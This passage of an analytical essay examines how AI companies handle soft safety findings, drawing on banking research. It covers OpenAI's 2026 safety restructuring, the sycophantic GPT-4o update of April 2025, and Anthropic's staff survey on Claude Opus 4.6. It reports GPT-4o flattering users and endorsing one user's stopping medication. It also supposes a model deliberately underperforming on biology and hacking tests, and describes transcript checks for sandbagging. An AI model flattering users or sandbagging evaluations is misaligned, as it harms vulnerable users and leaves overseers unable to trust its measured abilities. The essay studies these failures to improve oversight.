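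After an added layer, new lending of this kind fell by 9.9%, with 4.5% fewer borrowers and a smaller average loan. Late payments were 30% higher and returns 15% lower. About 5% of borrowers at an average branch fell at least 60 days behind within a year, so a 30% increase would raise that to about 6.5%. Loan sizes also became more uniform, as one would expect if managers knew less about how borrowers differed.

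The opposite happened with larger loans, because a branch with a more senior manager could approve them itself instead of sending them to a distant office. Branches made more of these loans after the change and gathered more information about them, which makes it less likely that the reorganised branches were simply getting worse at everything. Applications that had to leave the branch took two months on average, compared with ten days for those that didn't, mostly because the files went by post. AI companies don't have postal delays, but their review meetings happen only once a week, which can also hold up a finding.

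For a branch, the losses on small loans outweighed the gains on large ones. The bank as a whole may still have benefited, because senior offices had more time for other work, and its profits rose over the period. Skrastins and Vig make no causal claim about this, since they had no second bank for comparison. Like Liberti and Mian, they can't determine whether discouraged managers or poor communication caused the losses.

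*Effects of Team Hierarchies on Bond Investing* (Massa and Zhang, 2017) similarly found that fund managers in hierarchical teams had less incentive to collect and share soft information. Their funds invested less in local firms, followed the market more closely and performed worse.

### From a loan office to an AI lab

Stein's model fits one common situation in an AI lab quite well. Suppose a biology specialist notices that a model becomes evasive about one kind of experiment, and thinks she would need two weeks and some extra computing to find out why. The head of safety has a chart showing a sharp rise in hacking scores, so he gives the computing to the hacking team. He may be right, but the specialist has learned that an odd impression won't get her the resources to investigate it, and next time she may run only the standard tests. The lab would then miss a finding because she never looked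 into it, not because a summary left it out. Researchers have not yet measured how often this happens at AI companies.

The model's assumption about people's aims fits AI labs less well. It assumes managers want bigger budgets, but many testers want to know whether an AI model is dangerous and would keep looking even if nobody rewarded them. Being overruled should therefore reduce their effort less than it would a loan officer's. They can still run out of time and computing power, which someone above them controls.

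The incentives around hard findings also differ. In the model, both managers want to prove their projects are good, whereas in a lab the safety team has reason to document danger and the launch team to document safety. This could help an executive if the safety team has enough staff to compete, because each side will look for evidence the other would leave out.

The most important difference is who bears the harm from a mistake. When a loan officer misjudges a borrower, the bank loses money and can hold the officer responsible. At the Indian bank, managers stayed accountable for bad loans for up to three years on average, even after moving to another branch. If an AI company misjudges a release, it may harm people who never dealt with the company. Delegating the release decision to a research group would give it to people who know the model well, but who also want to launch it and won't bear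 most of the harm.

To extend the worked example to these outsiders, suppose the public wants a response 0.2 stronger than the executive does, and he delegates to a product manager who wants one 0.1 weaker than he does. His average squared error falls from about 0.031 to 0.01, but the public's rises from about 0.071 to 0.09. If he delegates to the cautious tester instead, his error is again 0.01, and the public's also falls to 0.01. These figures are invented, but they show that a company could use information better by delegating and still make the outcome worse for everyone else.

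Skrastins and Vig's Indian study offers some evidence on this conflict. It compared states with more and less corruption, measured by the share of survey respondents who had paid a bribe for banking services. An added layer did much less damage in the more corrupt states, presumably because a senior manager who can overrule a junior one also makes bribes less useful. Wanting to meet a launch date, though very different from taking a bribe, also gives the person with local knowledge a reason to misuse it. The more a lab's research groups want to launch, the more valuable a layer of supervision is, even if some soft findings are lost in it.

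### Central and embedded testers

A lab can put its testers in a central safety team or spread them among the groups that build models. A central team can test every model the same way, notice when a model is evasive on both biology and hacking, and refuse to let one group use an easier standard than another. Its members also don't depend on the launch team for promotion. But they often see a model late, and they may not hear that engineers restarted its training twice or that an earlier version behaved strangely.

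Embedded testers hear these things at lunch. The Argentine evidence suggests that colleagues who work near them will also be better at judging how seriously to take their worries. But those colleagues usually want the launch to go ahead, and so does the manager who decides the tester's bonus. If the tester shades her report to match the manager's view, embedding her may leave the executive with less evidence, even though it gave her better access to it.

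A company could combine the two by seating testers with the research groups while the central team hires them, pays them and sets their standard tests. This costs money, and engineers may talk less freely in front of someone they regard as an inspector. It also doesn't solve the problem of soft findings that nobody above the tester can check.

Part of the answer may be to delegate the power to delay a release but not the power to approve one. A tester could hold a model for three days while someone investigates, without having to convince anyone first. If she is wrong, the company loses three days, whereas an embedded product manager who wrongly approves a release may harm outsiders. The three-day limit also protects the company from a tester who would object to everything. A tester might still hesitate to use the power, because every colleague with a deadline would know she had delayed the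 launch.

An AI company can't delegate release decisions as fully as a bank can delegate lending. A bank can let 2,000 branches decide separately and tolerate some bad decisions, but an AI company usually releases the same model to everyone. Someone has to make that single decision, even if the company encourages local investigation.

### OpenAI's reorganisation in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI moved its safety teams closer to the people who build its models. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026), citing *Wired*, the head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff in a memo seen by *Wired* that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese. Glaese, previously vice president of research and head of alignment, became vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain, who had led safety teams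 at the company, became interim head of safety systems under her.

In his memo, Chen gave a reason that matters under the theory. OpenAI was training models much faster and had far less time between releases, which made safety work harder to coordinate. In a public statement he added that safety needed "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. If the change works as he describes, it should help soft findings, because testers will see models sooner and the person above them will understand the research well enough to judge a tentative worry.

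The drawback is that one person now has to deliver both research and safety. When the two conflict, Glaese can settle the matter before it reaches Chen or the chief executive. Even if her intentions are excellent, Chen and the chief executive may then hear one balanced view instead of two opposing ones, and not notice that there was a disagreement. The Safety Advisory Group, which reviews test results and advises leadership, could provide a second view, but only of the findings that reach it.

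In August, the *Financial Times* reported a further change at OpenAI. According to *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026), which relays the report, the company had shut down its preparedness team at the end of July and given the work to senior staff in existing teams, with separate people responsible for biology and for hacking. OpenAI reportedly regarded this as streamlining. *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli*, a report on the same story by the Italian news agency Adnkronos, adds that the team's head, Dylan Scandinaro, would stay at OpenAI to work on AI that improves itself.

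OpenAI denied that it had disbanded the team. A spokesperson told Constantin that the company had research leaders for hacking, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement, "all reporting to Saachi Jain, our head of safety". ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) includes the same statement. Constantin acknowledges in her article that she should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing, and notes that the *Financial Times* had not withdrawn its report. Outsiders have no published organisational chart to help them decide between the newspaper's report and the company's denial.

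The two sides agree that different people lead the work on different dangers. They disagree about whether a central team still connects those people, and the theory's predictions depend on whether one does.

If the *Financial Times* is right, each specialist works closely with people who know her subject, so more soft findings about that subject should reach her immediate colleagues. Findings that cut across subjects should be easier to miss. If a model deliberately does a little worse on both biology and hacking tests, each specialist may dismiss a few odd answers, while a single team that saw both sets might suspect the model of hiding what it can do. Standards could also diverge, with one group trying much harder than another to bring out a model's abilities. And if the existing teams have products or research to deliver, the specialists now answer to people with a reason to prefer good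 news. Test scores should be fairly unaffected by these changes, since an executive can still ask for them and have someone repeat the tests.

If OpenAI is right, Jain can compare results across subjects and insist on one standard. The risk then is the number of steps, since a tester's worry has to pass through her subject's leader, Jain and Glaese before it reaches Chen, unless someone takes it to the Safety Advisory Group or speaks to him directly. Stein's model predicts that this structure will pass hard findings up well, and that subject leaders competing for Jain's attention will produce plenty of them. It also predicts that testers will spend less time on things they can't document. Jain could counter this by giving her testers time to follow up odd impressions and by talking to them herself, which the Argentine results suggest would help.

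OpenAI's statement covers only the leaders. It doesn't specify whether the testers who work for them also belong to Jain's organisation, who sets the testers' pay, or who can reassign them. A company could have three safety leaders reporting to a central head while most of the testers answer to someone else. In that case, the preparedness team would still exist, as OpenAI maintains, but its findings would face many of the pressures that the *Financial Times* account implies.

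Either structure also depends on people who know how to interpret each other's warnings, and OpenAI lost several of them that summer. *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* describes an earlier restructuring that placed all safety governance under the Safety Advisory Group, chaired by Sandhini Agarwal. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reports that Agarwal left in July, the month Heidecke's departure became public. Jain had led safety teams at the company for years, so some of that shared understanding will have survived. But a tester whose hunches Heidecke or Agarwal had learned to trust would have to earn that trust again from someone else.

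## When good metrics overruled expert unease: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, although some of its expert testers thought the new version behaved a little oddly. Users soon complained that it flattered them and approved of almost anything they proposed, a fault researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI began withdrawing the update four days after the rollout started. The case is unusual because the company acknowledged that it had known of the testers' doubts when it decided to launch.

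The fullest account is OpenAI's post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) adds details from *New York Times* interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, some of whom spoke with OpenAI's approval and others anonymously.

### The evidence before the launch

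OpenAI says it made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that for the April update, engineers built many versions, kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety, and tested those on some of ChatGPT's users. The version that did best was called HH internally.

OpenAI describes four kinds of evidence that it collects before such a launch:

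| Evidence | What it covers | Could it block a release? | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations (fixed sets of test questions) | Maths, coding, chat, personality, general usefulness | Not described as blocking | Generally good |
| Expert spot checks, or "vibe checks" | How the model comes across in use | Not described as blocking | Some testers said the behaviour "felt" slightly off |
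| Safety evaluations | Mostly help for malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Yes | No failure reported |
| Small user trials (A/B tests) | Users' ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage | Not described as blocking | Users liked it |

The tests that could block a launch mainly covered harm that a malicious user might do with the model's help. A flattering model could pass them all, because it harms users who have no malicious intent. OpenAI also had some tests for made-up facts and deception, but used them more to track progress than to block a launch. For potentially frontier models, it adds red-teaming and tests for catastrophic dangers. The post-mortem doesn't mention running these on the April update, which OpenAI had expected to be "fairly subtle".

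None of the deployment tests measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, included an instruction not to be sycophantic. Staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time, and researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but that research wasn't yet part of the launch process. Anthropic had already developed a sycophancy test in 2022.

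The user trial was also weaker evidence than it looked. OpenAI had trained the new version partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and later concluded that its changes had together weakened the main training signal that kept sycophancy in check. The trial's measures included the same kind of ratings, so the new version would probably do well whether it had become more useful or just more flattering.

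### Launch and rollback

OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good results "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the update, citing positive signals from users who had tried the model. In its post-mortem, OpenAI described the decision as "the wrong call".

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. OpenAI monitored the model for two days, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Users had reported, among other things, that ChatGPT endorsed one person's decision to stop taking medication. Late on Sunday night the company changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation, to limit the damage. It began a full rollback on Monday 28 April, which took about 24 hours. On Tuesday afternoon the chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that the rollback was complete for free users and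 that paying users would follow, according to Fortune.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI rolled back to GG, a version from late March that was also sycophantic. Altman had publicly complained about "the last couple of" updates. But GG was better at maths, science and coding than earlier versions, and OpenAI didn't want to lose those gains. The journalists found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. The withdrawn version, HH, was live for only a few days, so it can't explain a pattern they trace through the spring and summer.

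### What the testers had reported

The experts' concern about the GPT-4o update reached OpenAI's decision-makers in time, and they considered it but gave it less weight than the metrics. In most of the failures that organisational theory describes, the finding gets lost or arrives too late. At Challenger, for example, the engineers' doubts never reached the top of NASA. A better route for passing concerns upward would not have changed OpenAI's decision unless it had also made the concern clearer.

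Accounts differ on how clear the concern was. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing and that some testers were more worried about the change in tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, however, report that the Model Behavior team, which looks after ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users with over-the-top language. Three employees told them that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

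Both accounts could be accurate. People may have used the word in Slack without writing it in their test notes, and whoever made the decision may never have read the channel. If so, the testers had a specific complaint that somebody could have tested, but the decision-makers heard only a feeling too vague to test. The post-mortem doesn't reveal how many testers objected, how many were content, or what any of them wrote.

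OpenAI's post-mortem doesn't name the person who approved the launch. Hill and Valentino-DeVries identify Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, as overseeing the update, but he didn't necessarily approve its launch. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), written by four former US government technologists, rightly asks who authorised the release and what internal reports on sycophancy exist, but the post-mortem doesn't answer either question.

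In March, Altman and other leaders had received a related warning in puzzling emails from users who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Altman forwarded some to senior colleagues and asked them to look into it. The emails concerned earlier versions, but together with the testers' remarks they would have made flattery an obvious thing to check. Neither account mentions anyone connecting the emails with the testers' remarks before the launch.

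### Whether the decision was unreasonable

Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, thinks the biggest mistake was to let automated tests and user trials overrule the vibe checks. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, is more sympathetic to OpenAI. He estimates that it had hundreds of signals to check, most of which looked good, and points out that researchers are used to trusting what they can measure. Models that feel odd are also common. Many programmers disliked Claude 3.7 and preferred its predecessor, for example, but its faults were minor. If testers often find something odd about good models, a manager can't stop a launch every time they do.

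How much weight an objection deserves depends on how often testers object to good updates as well as bad ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that 5% of updates are bad, and that testers object to 80% of the bad ones and 20% of the good ones. Out of 1,000 updates, testers would object to 40 of the 50 bad ones and 190 of the 950 good ones. Only 40 of the 230 updates that drew an objection, or about 17%, would be bad. That is more than three times the original 5% risk, but most objections would still be false alarms.

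With a 17% chance of a bad launch, holding the update would be worthwhile if a bad launch did more than about six times as much harm as the delay, assuming that the delay always let the company find and fix the fault. OpenAI may have expected a bad launch to do little harm because it could restore the old version within a day. But Georgetown Law cites the company's estimate that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so even a few days of bad advice could do a lot of harm. The version OpenAI restored also had some of the same fault.

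The 17% depends on the testers' track record. If they objected to only 5% of good updates, an objection would mean a 46% chance that the update was bad, and if they objected to half of them, only about 8%. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the company kept such a record. Building one from launches alone would have been slow, because at five major updates a year, testers with the original error rates would raise about one false alarm a year and catch a bad update about once in five years. A lab could learn faster by recording its testers' opinion of every candidate version, including those it never releases, and checking those opinions later against more thorough tests.

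Good test results should lower the 17% risk only if bad updates are less likely than good ones to get them. Suppose the tests look good for 95% of good updates but only half of bad ones. Good results would then lower the risk to about 10%. If no test measures a fault, good results are equally likely with or without it, and the risk stays at 17%. The user trial might even have raised the risk. If all the bad updates were bad because they flattered users, and flattering versions won user trials 90% of the time while sound ones won 60%, a win would raise the risk to about 24%.

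The decision looks weakest here, because the offline tests were good evidence about maths and coding but had little bearing on the testers' complaint that the model's manner was wrong. The launch team seems to have treated the test results and the complaint as conflicting evidence on a single question. It also put the burden of proof on the testers, who would have needed numbers of their own to outweigh the test results.

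The role of commercial pressure is harder to judge. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that by April 2025 the rate at which people returned to ChatGPT each day or week had become an important measure for the product team, and that HH did well on it. Lambert had heard from leading people who train model behaviour at several labs that they weren't thinking about user retention at all, and he regards the episode as a plain error of training and evaluation. The two accounts describe different groups, since the people who trained the model may not have cared about daily use, while those who chose between versions did. A manager in the second group would have had a reason to give the user trial more weight than it deserved, even without wanting to manipulate anyone.

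OpenAI described the choice as one between launching and withholding the update, but it had a less drastic option than withholding. It could have waited a few days and asked the testers what exactly felt off. It could then have given the old and new versions the same hundred bad business plans and counted how often each praised them. If the new version praised far more, the testers' unease would have become a finding that any executive could check. If it didn't, OpenAI would have had a much better reason to launch. The post-mortem doesn't mention any such check. It was defensible not to hold the update indefinitely over a vague objection, but much less defensible to launch without looking into it.

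### The promise to block on qualitative signals

OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. In a longer post-mortem on 2 May, OpenAI promised to change its review process. It would explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch and treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as reasons to block it. It would also block launches based on "proxy measurements or qualitative signals", even when user trials looked good. OpenAI said it would give spot checks more weight, build better tests, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and publish the known limitations of even small updates.

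The promise of better tests is the easiest to confirm. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) includes a sycophancy score on which lower is better. GPT-4o scored 0.145, and the two main GPT-5 models scored 0.052 and 0.040. In early trials with real users, sycophantic answers from the faster GPT-5 model were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying ones. However, OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a training signal. If the same scoring method produced the published results, the model had in effect been trained to do well on the test, much as HH had been trained to do well in the user trial.

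OpenAI turned other concerns into tests in the following months. In October 2025, it described new work with more than 170 mental health experts and published results from new sets of test conversations. By November, it had added mental health and emotional reliance to its standard safety review before deployment, according to the GPT-5.1 system card. The card also reports that the faster version of GPT-5.1 scored slightly worse on mental health than the October model, though better than the August one. OpenAI thus published the limitations of a fairly small update, as it had promised. It still released the model, so a somewhat worse score doesn't automatically stop a launch.

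In March 2026, a similar conflict arose between two kinds of measurement. Some of GPT-5.3 Instant's offline safety scores had got worse, but a trial with users showed no increase in undesirable responses about self-harm. OpenAI undertook to investigate the disparity but, as in April 2025, released the model first. This decision was better informed than the earlier one because the company had checked for the specific harm during the trial, instead of asking only whether users were happy.

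OpenAI made a more promising change with GPT-5.4 Thinking. It took recent conversations with an older model, removed identifying details, had the new model write a new final reply to each, and used software to label the results. This lets OpenAI estimate before release how often a behaviour would appear in ordinary use. The method might have caught HH's flattery if OpenAI had included flattery among the labels.

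By September 2026, OpenAI was describing a "blocking alignment evaluation process" that GPT-6 Astra had to go through before even staff could use it. So OpenAI can now stop a model because of its behaviour, at least when an evaluation detects the problem. There is no public example of the company stopping one because experienced testers were uneasy but had no evaluation results to support them, which was the situation in April 2025. OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra that same September, but that model had reportedly failed internal tests.

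The lack of an example doesn't prove that OpenAI broke its promise. Its system cards are unlikely to contain one, since OpenAI says they report offline evaluations except where noted, and a version that testers persuaded the company not to release would have no card. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, relaying a *Wall Street Journal* report of October 2026, mentions two outside studies in which newer models handled vulnerable users better than before, or were less likely to reinforce delusions. This doesn't show that OpenAI kept its promise, because better training could have produced those improvements without giving testers any more influence over a launch.

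On 12 June 2026, a coalition of 42 state attorneys general served OpenAI with a subpoena covering its records on sycophancy, among other subjects, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026). If those records include the testers' notes and the Slack channel's messages, investigators could compare what the testers wrote about HH with what the person who approved it read.

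## Turning staff judgement into a reportable result: Anthropic's survey on Claude Opus 4.6

In February 2026, Anthropic had to decide whether its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, could do the job of a junior AI researcher. Automated tests could no longer settle this, so the company surveyed 16 employees and reported that none of them thought the model could. The survey turned opinions that an executive couldn't check into a count that anyone could pass on, which OpenAI had not tried to do with its testers' doubts about GPT-4o. But five of the 16 had first answered differently, and one of those five never gave the answer that the count implied.

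### Why the decision rested on 16 people

Anthropic's policy at the time included a threshold for AI research, which a model would cross if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Such a model might help build more powerful ones faster than anyone could make them safe. Once a model crossed the threshold, Anthropic had to protect it well against theft and show in writing that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals of its own.

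The company had run a similar survey three months earlier. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 explains that the model's benchmark scores had just become high enough that the company could no longer easily rule the threshold out. None of the 18 employees surveyed, all among the model's heaviest users, thought it could fully automate the job. Anthropic expected to rely on such judgements more often. It predicted that models would soon manage every short, well-defined task that a human expert can, and would fall short mainly in work that lasts for weeks and involves other people, which is much harder to test.

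By the time of Opus 4.6, most of the tests were saturated, meaning that the model scored too well for them to show what it couldn't do. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) lists the results. On one set of research tasks, the model scored 0.613, just above the limit of 0.6 that Anthropic used to rule out equivalence to an entry-level researcher. The tests' designer had chosen 0.6 by judgement, so even this limit was partly a soft finding. On another set, the model was at or near the maximum on most tasks. It solved about 21 of 45 difficult programming problems, slightly below the 50% limit that thezvi gives for that test in *Claude Opus 4.6*.

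A score below these limits would have been good evidence that the model couldn't do a researcher's job, but a score above them didn't prove that it could, because the job also involves deciding what is worth doing and keeping a project going for weeks. Once the model had passed most of the limits, the tests gave little support to either conclusion. Anthropic wrote that its determination rested "primarily on an internal survey of Anthropic staff", and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who made the decision, had little other evidence.

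### How five dissenting answers became none

The survey's key question was whether the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools and scaffolding (the software that helps a model carry out long tasks). Anthropic deliberately included people from general research, infrastructure and maintenance as well as heavy users, which made the sample more representative. However, some of the respondents' experience was with versions other than the final one.

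Anthropic later showed the questions to METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do. The survey was titled "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey" (ASL-4 is the stricter level of safeguards that a more dangerous model would need). It began by telling staff that it was one of the main inputs for ruling ASL-4 out or in. The key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) doesn't treat telling staff the survey's purpose as improper. But METR thought the title and opening could make staff somewhat more likely to give answers that would rule ASL-4 out, and that the table's heading might lead them to understate what the model could do.

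The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who put the chance at 1% had to choose the same answer as someone who put it at 45%.

Eleven people chose it. Three thought the model was likely to become a replacement with such improvements, and two thought it could already be one. Anthropic then contacted only those five to clarify their views. Several of them had given other answers that seemed to conflict with this one, which was a reason to follow up. For example, some thought the model probably couldn't handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic wrote that all five had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or were more pessimistic on reflection.

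The system card for Opus 4.6, which thezvi quotes, gave both the original split and the final result, "0 of 16". The risk report gave only the final result: "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined." It referred readers to the system card for details, but a director who read only the risk report would not have learned that anyone had disagreed.

The risk report also left out the word "modest" when describing the improvements. METR called this a minor issue, but the word could have affected people's answers. Several respondents thought the model had enough "raw power" for the job but was held back by problems with context, tools and scaffolding that would take significant effort to solve. They could truthfully say modest improvements wouldn't be enough while believing that a large effort might be. On one test of how much the model could speed up a piece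 of code, an experimental scaffold more than doubled its usual result. thezvi hoped everyone who gave an opinion had known about that scaffold.

### What METR found

METR reviewed the risk report's section on automated research in March and April 2026, under terms that let Anthropic veto publication. Anthropic had contacted five people, and it told METR that one of them never directly said the model fell short of the threshold. Anthropic had still counted this person with the others, explaining that the respondent "was clearly answering something different".

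METR concluded that the sentence about "none of the participants" was inaccurate. It proposed saying instead that one participant had not directly answered the question, and that the other fifteen, after the follow-up, put the chance below 50%. This wording discloses the follow-up and makes a much weaker claim, although only one answer differs. "None believed" suggests that 16 people had considered the idea and rejected it, whereas putting the chance below 50% leaves room for considerable doubt.

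METR also considered whether the follow-up had influenced people's answers, noting that employees may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey. It had no reason to expect that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, though it saw only summaries of the exchanges. thezvi was more suspicious and wondered whether the messages had in effect reminded people how important it was not to answer yes. In thezvi's first post on the system card, the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh sees "clear potential for groupthink and professional/social pressure". Neither critic offers evidence that pressure changed an answer.

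Following up with only one group can bias a survey even if nobody feels pressured. Suppose one in five respondents misread the question, some imagining a threshold that was too easy and others one that was too hard. About two of the eleven who answered "unlikely" would then have misread it, and might have changed their answers if contacted. Because Anthropic contacted only the people who rated the model highly, its corrections could only lower the number of high ratings.

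METR had more serious doubts about what the survey could show. It was sceptical that people can accurately judge how AI affects their own work, or how much more they could get out of a model they have barely used. It also argued that AI could speed up research dangerously without fully replacing a junior researcher. For example, progress might speed up enormously if models ran and analysed all the experiments while people chose the overall direction.

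METR nevertheless agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. In the summary of its original review, METR (2026) wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in Anthropic's report. It was persuaded by other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the lack of credible reports, months after release, that the model had automated research in any dangerous field. Anthropic also gave METR unpublished material, such as examples of the model's mistakes, which METR found useful but not sufficient.

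METR published its review on 8 May 2026, along with a second version that assumed Anthropic would correct the sentence. It is unclear whether Anthropic did. The February risk report has the original wording, and no corrected version has come to light. Anthropic's public log of safety policy changes lists no correction up to 26 May, but the company could have replaced the report without logging it. Anthropic does sometimes revise its published judgements. In August it raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing recent security incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026).

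### Anthropic's side

Most of what critics know about the survey comes from Anthropic. The company published the original split when it could have published only the final count, and it told METR about the missing answer. It described the case for ruling out the threshold as "more tenuous than for any previous model" and warned that such assessments would become "substantially more ambiguous in the future". Anyone who read the whole system card would have known the decision was close.

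A mistake about the threshold would probably have changed little in practice. When Anthropic released Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for every clearly more capable model, whether or not the model crossed the threshold, and it published one for Opus 4.6 on 10 February. Opus 4.6 also already had the level of security that the threshold would have required.

Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was much less forgiving. In a comment that thezvi quotes, he called relying on a survey "crazy" and thought that Anthropic's original commitments would probably have required it to pause development. In the system card, Anthropic used the survey to decide whether the model had crossed one threshold, for which the company had largely prepared. Later that month, the risk report used the survey as the main support for a broader claim, that the catastrophic risk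 from automated research was very low.

### What a count leaves out

Turning a judgement into a number makes it easier to pass on, partly by removing the doubt. An executive can repeat "0 of 16" to the board without knowing any of the 16 people, but the figure doesn't show how sure they were or why some changed their minds. The nineteenth-century credit agencies lost useful information in the same way when they reduced local opinion to two scores. METR could correct the total, but even a correct total wouldn't show whether the respondents were right about the model.

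Two groups can produce the same count of answers while holding very different views. Suppose that 12 of 16 people at one company put the chance that a model can do the job at 5%, three put it at 30%, and one puts it at 60%, for an average of about 13%. At another company, 15 people put it at 45% and one at 60%, for an average of about 46%. If people could only accept or reject Anthropic's lowest answer, both groups would produce 15 answers of "unlikely" and one dissent, even though the second group thinks the odds are close to even.

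For a company that wants to rule an ability out, this is a large difference. thezvi argues that even a 10% chance should have been enough to treat Opus 4.6 as over the threshold. A company that applied that standard everywhere would trigger many safeguards too early. But a 50% cut-off goes far in the other direction. It in effect puts the burden of proof on the people who think the model is dangerous, since it counts a respondent who is seriously worried but not convinced the same as one who isn't worried at all.

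A small sample adds uncertainty. If one in six of Anthropic's technical staff had thought the model met the threshold, a random sample of 16 people would have included none of them about one time in twenty.

### How to harden a judgement well

METR recommended that Anthropic word the survey more neutrally and survey more people. It also wanted Anthropic to add an answer such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)" or let people enter any percentage. It asked Anthropic to describe what access respondents had to the model, and for how long, so that readers could judge how well the respondents knew it.

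A person who forecasts 3% may have no better reason for that number than for 8%. Keeping the forecasts and checking them later would help. The survey asked about a three-month period that ended in May 2026, so Anthropic could have checked whether anyone had turned the model into a replacement by then, though the check would be fair only if someone had seriously tried.

Everyone should get the same follow-up. If the answers suggest people misunderstood the threshold, the company can explain it to all 16 and let them answer again. That would take perhaps a few hours more than contacting only five of them. Someone with no stake in the release should handle the replies, and the company should keep both sets of answers. Respondents would probably speak more freely if their managers couldn't see who had said what.

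The published result should include the dissent. Anthropic could have written in one sentence that eleven people thought the model unlikely to qualify, three thought it likely with improvements and two thought it already did, and that after a follow-up four of those five changed their answer to "unlikely" while one didn't answer directly. A director could then have asked the two who thought the model already qualified what they had seen it do.

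The two people in the minority could be right and their eleven colleagues wrong if the two had found an unusually good way to use the model. They could also have overrated the model after one good week. A company can find out by asking them to demonstrate what they did, which would turn part of their opinion into evidence that others can check.

A company should also decide beforehand how it will use the answers. thezvi asked how many people would have had to say yes to change Anthropic's decision, and whether it was more than one. If the company hasn't set that number before the results arrive, an executive who wants to release the model can set it higher than the number of people who dissented.

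### Later surveys and a new threshold

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced its policy and changed the threshold for AI research from the ability to replace a junior researcher to a doubling of the rate of progress, meaning two years of 2018–2024 progress compressed into one. In April, Anthropic clarified that this meant progress in the overall abilities of AI, not in the productivity of researchers. The new threshold partly addresses METR's objection, since AI could double the rate of progress without fully replacing anyone. It is also harder to survey staff about, because an employee may know whether a model can do a colleague's job but is poorly placed to judge the pace of a whole field.

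Anthropic still surveyed its staff about its next major model, Claude Mythos Preview. According to hugobowne, in *Claude Mythos Preview*, the model had by then saturated all of the company's automated research tests, and Anthropic ruled out the risk from automated research with less confidence than ever. The blog post *excerpts and notes on mythos model card* reports that one of 18 participants thought the company already had a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher or engineer, so this time Anthropic's published count included a dissenter. Anthropic's system card also gives examples of the model falling short of the company's researchers. These let readers see some of the evidence behind staff opinions, although a company can choose which failures to show.

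The surveys also produced a productivity figure that people found hard to interpret. Staff had estimated that Opus 4.6 made them 30% to 700% more productive, with a median of 100%. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic published a figure of about four times normal productivity and said it took this seriously. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* discusses what the figure could mean. If it means that Anthropic would be equally happy to have every technical employee do four hours of work for each hour they now put in, the author would expect powerful AI much sooner. If employees meant only that the model made certain tasks four times as fast, the figure would be far less dramatic. Under the clarified threshold, neither reading would be enough by itself to show that AI was doubling the rate of progress.

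In May, Anthropic (2026) took a different approach with Claude Opus 4.8. It concluded that the model was no more capable than Mythos Preview and that catastrophic risks therefore remained low. The argument is reasonable if the comparison is sound, but any mistake in the judgement about Mythos Preview would carry over to Opus 4.8.

By August, Anthropic was again reporting scores for how well its models could substitute for its researchers. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) gives the scores as 54.8% for Mythos Preview, 50.3% for the later Mythos 5 and 62.8% for an unreleased model called Model 2. But on a broader index of ability, Model 2 was ahead by only about a month of ordinary progress. Someone still had to judge which measure was the better guide. SiliconANGLE reports that Anthropic decided it had not yet reached the threshold of doubled progress, but was "less confident in this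 assessment" than before.

### When the model does the rating

A company can also have a model judge the evidence. When Anthropic checked Opus 4.6 for sandbagging, it drew 1,000 transcripts at random from its tests of dangerous abilities and had an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, grade them. According to the system card, as thezvi quotes it, a researcher reviewed the flagged cases and found no explicit sandbagging. Anthropic conceded that this kind of assessment could easily miss subtler sandbagging.

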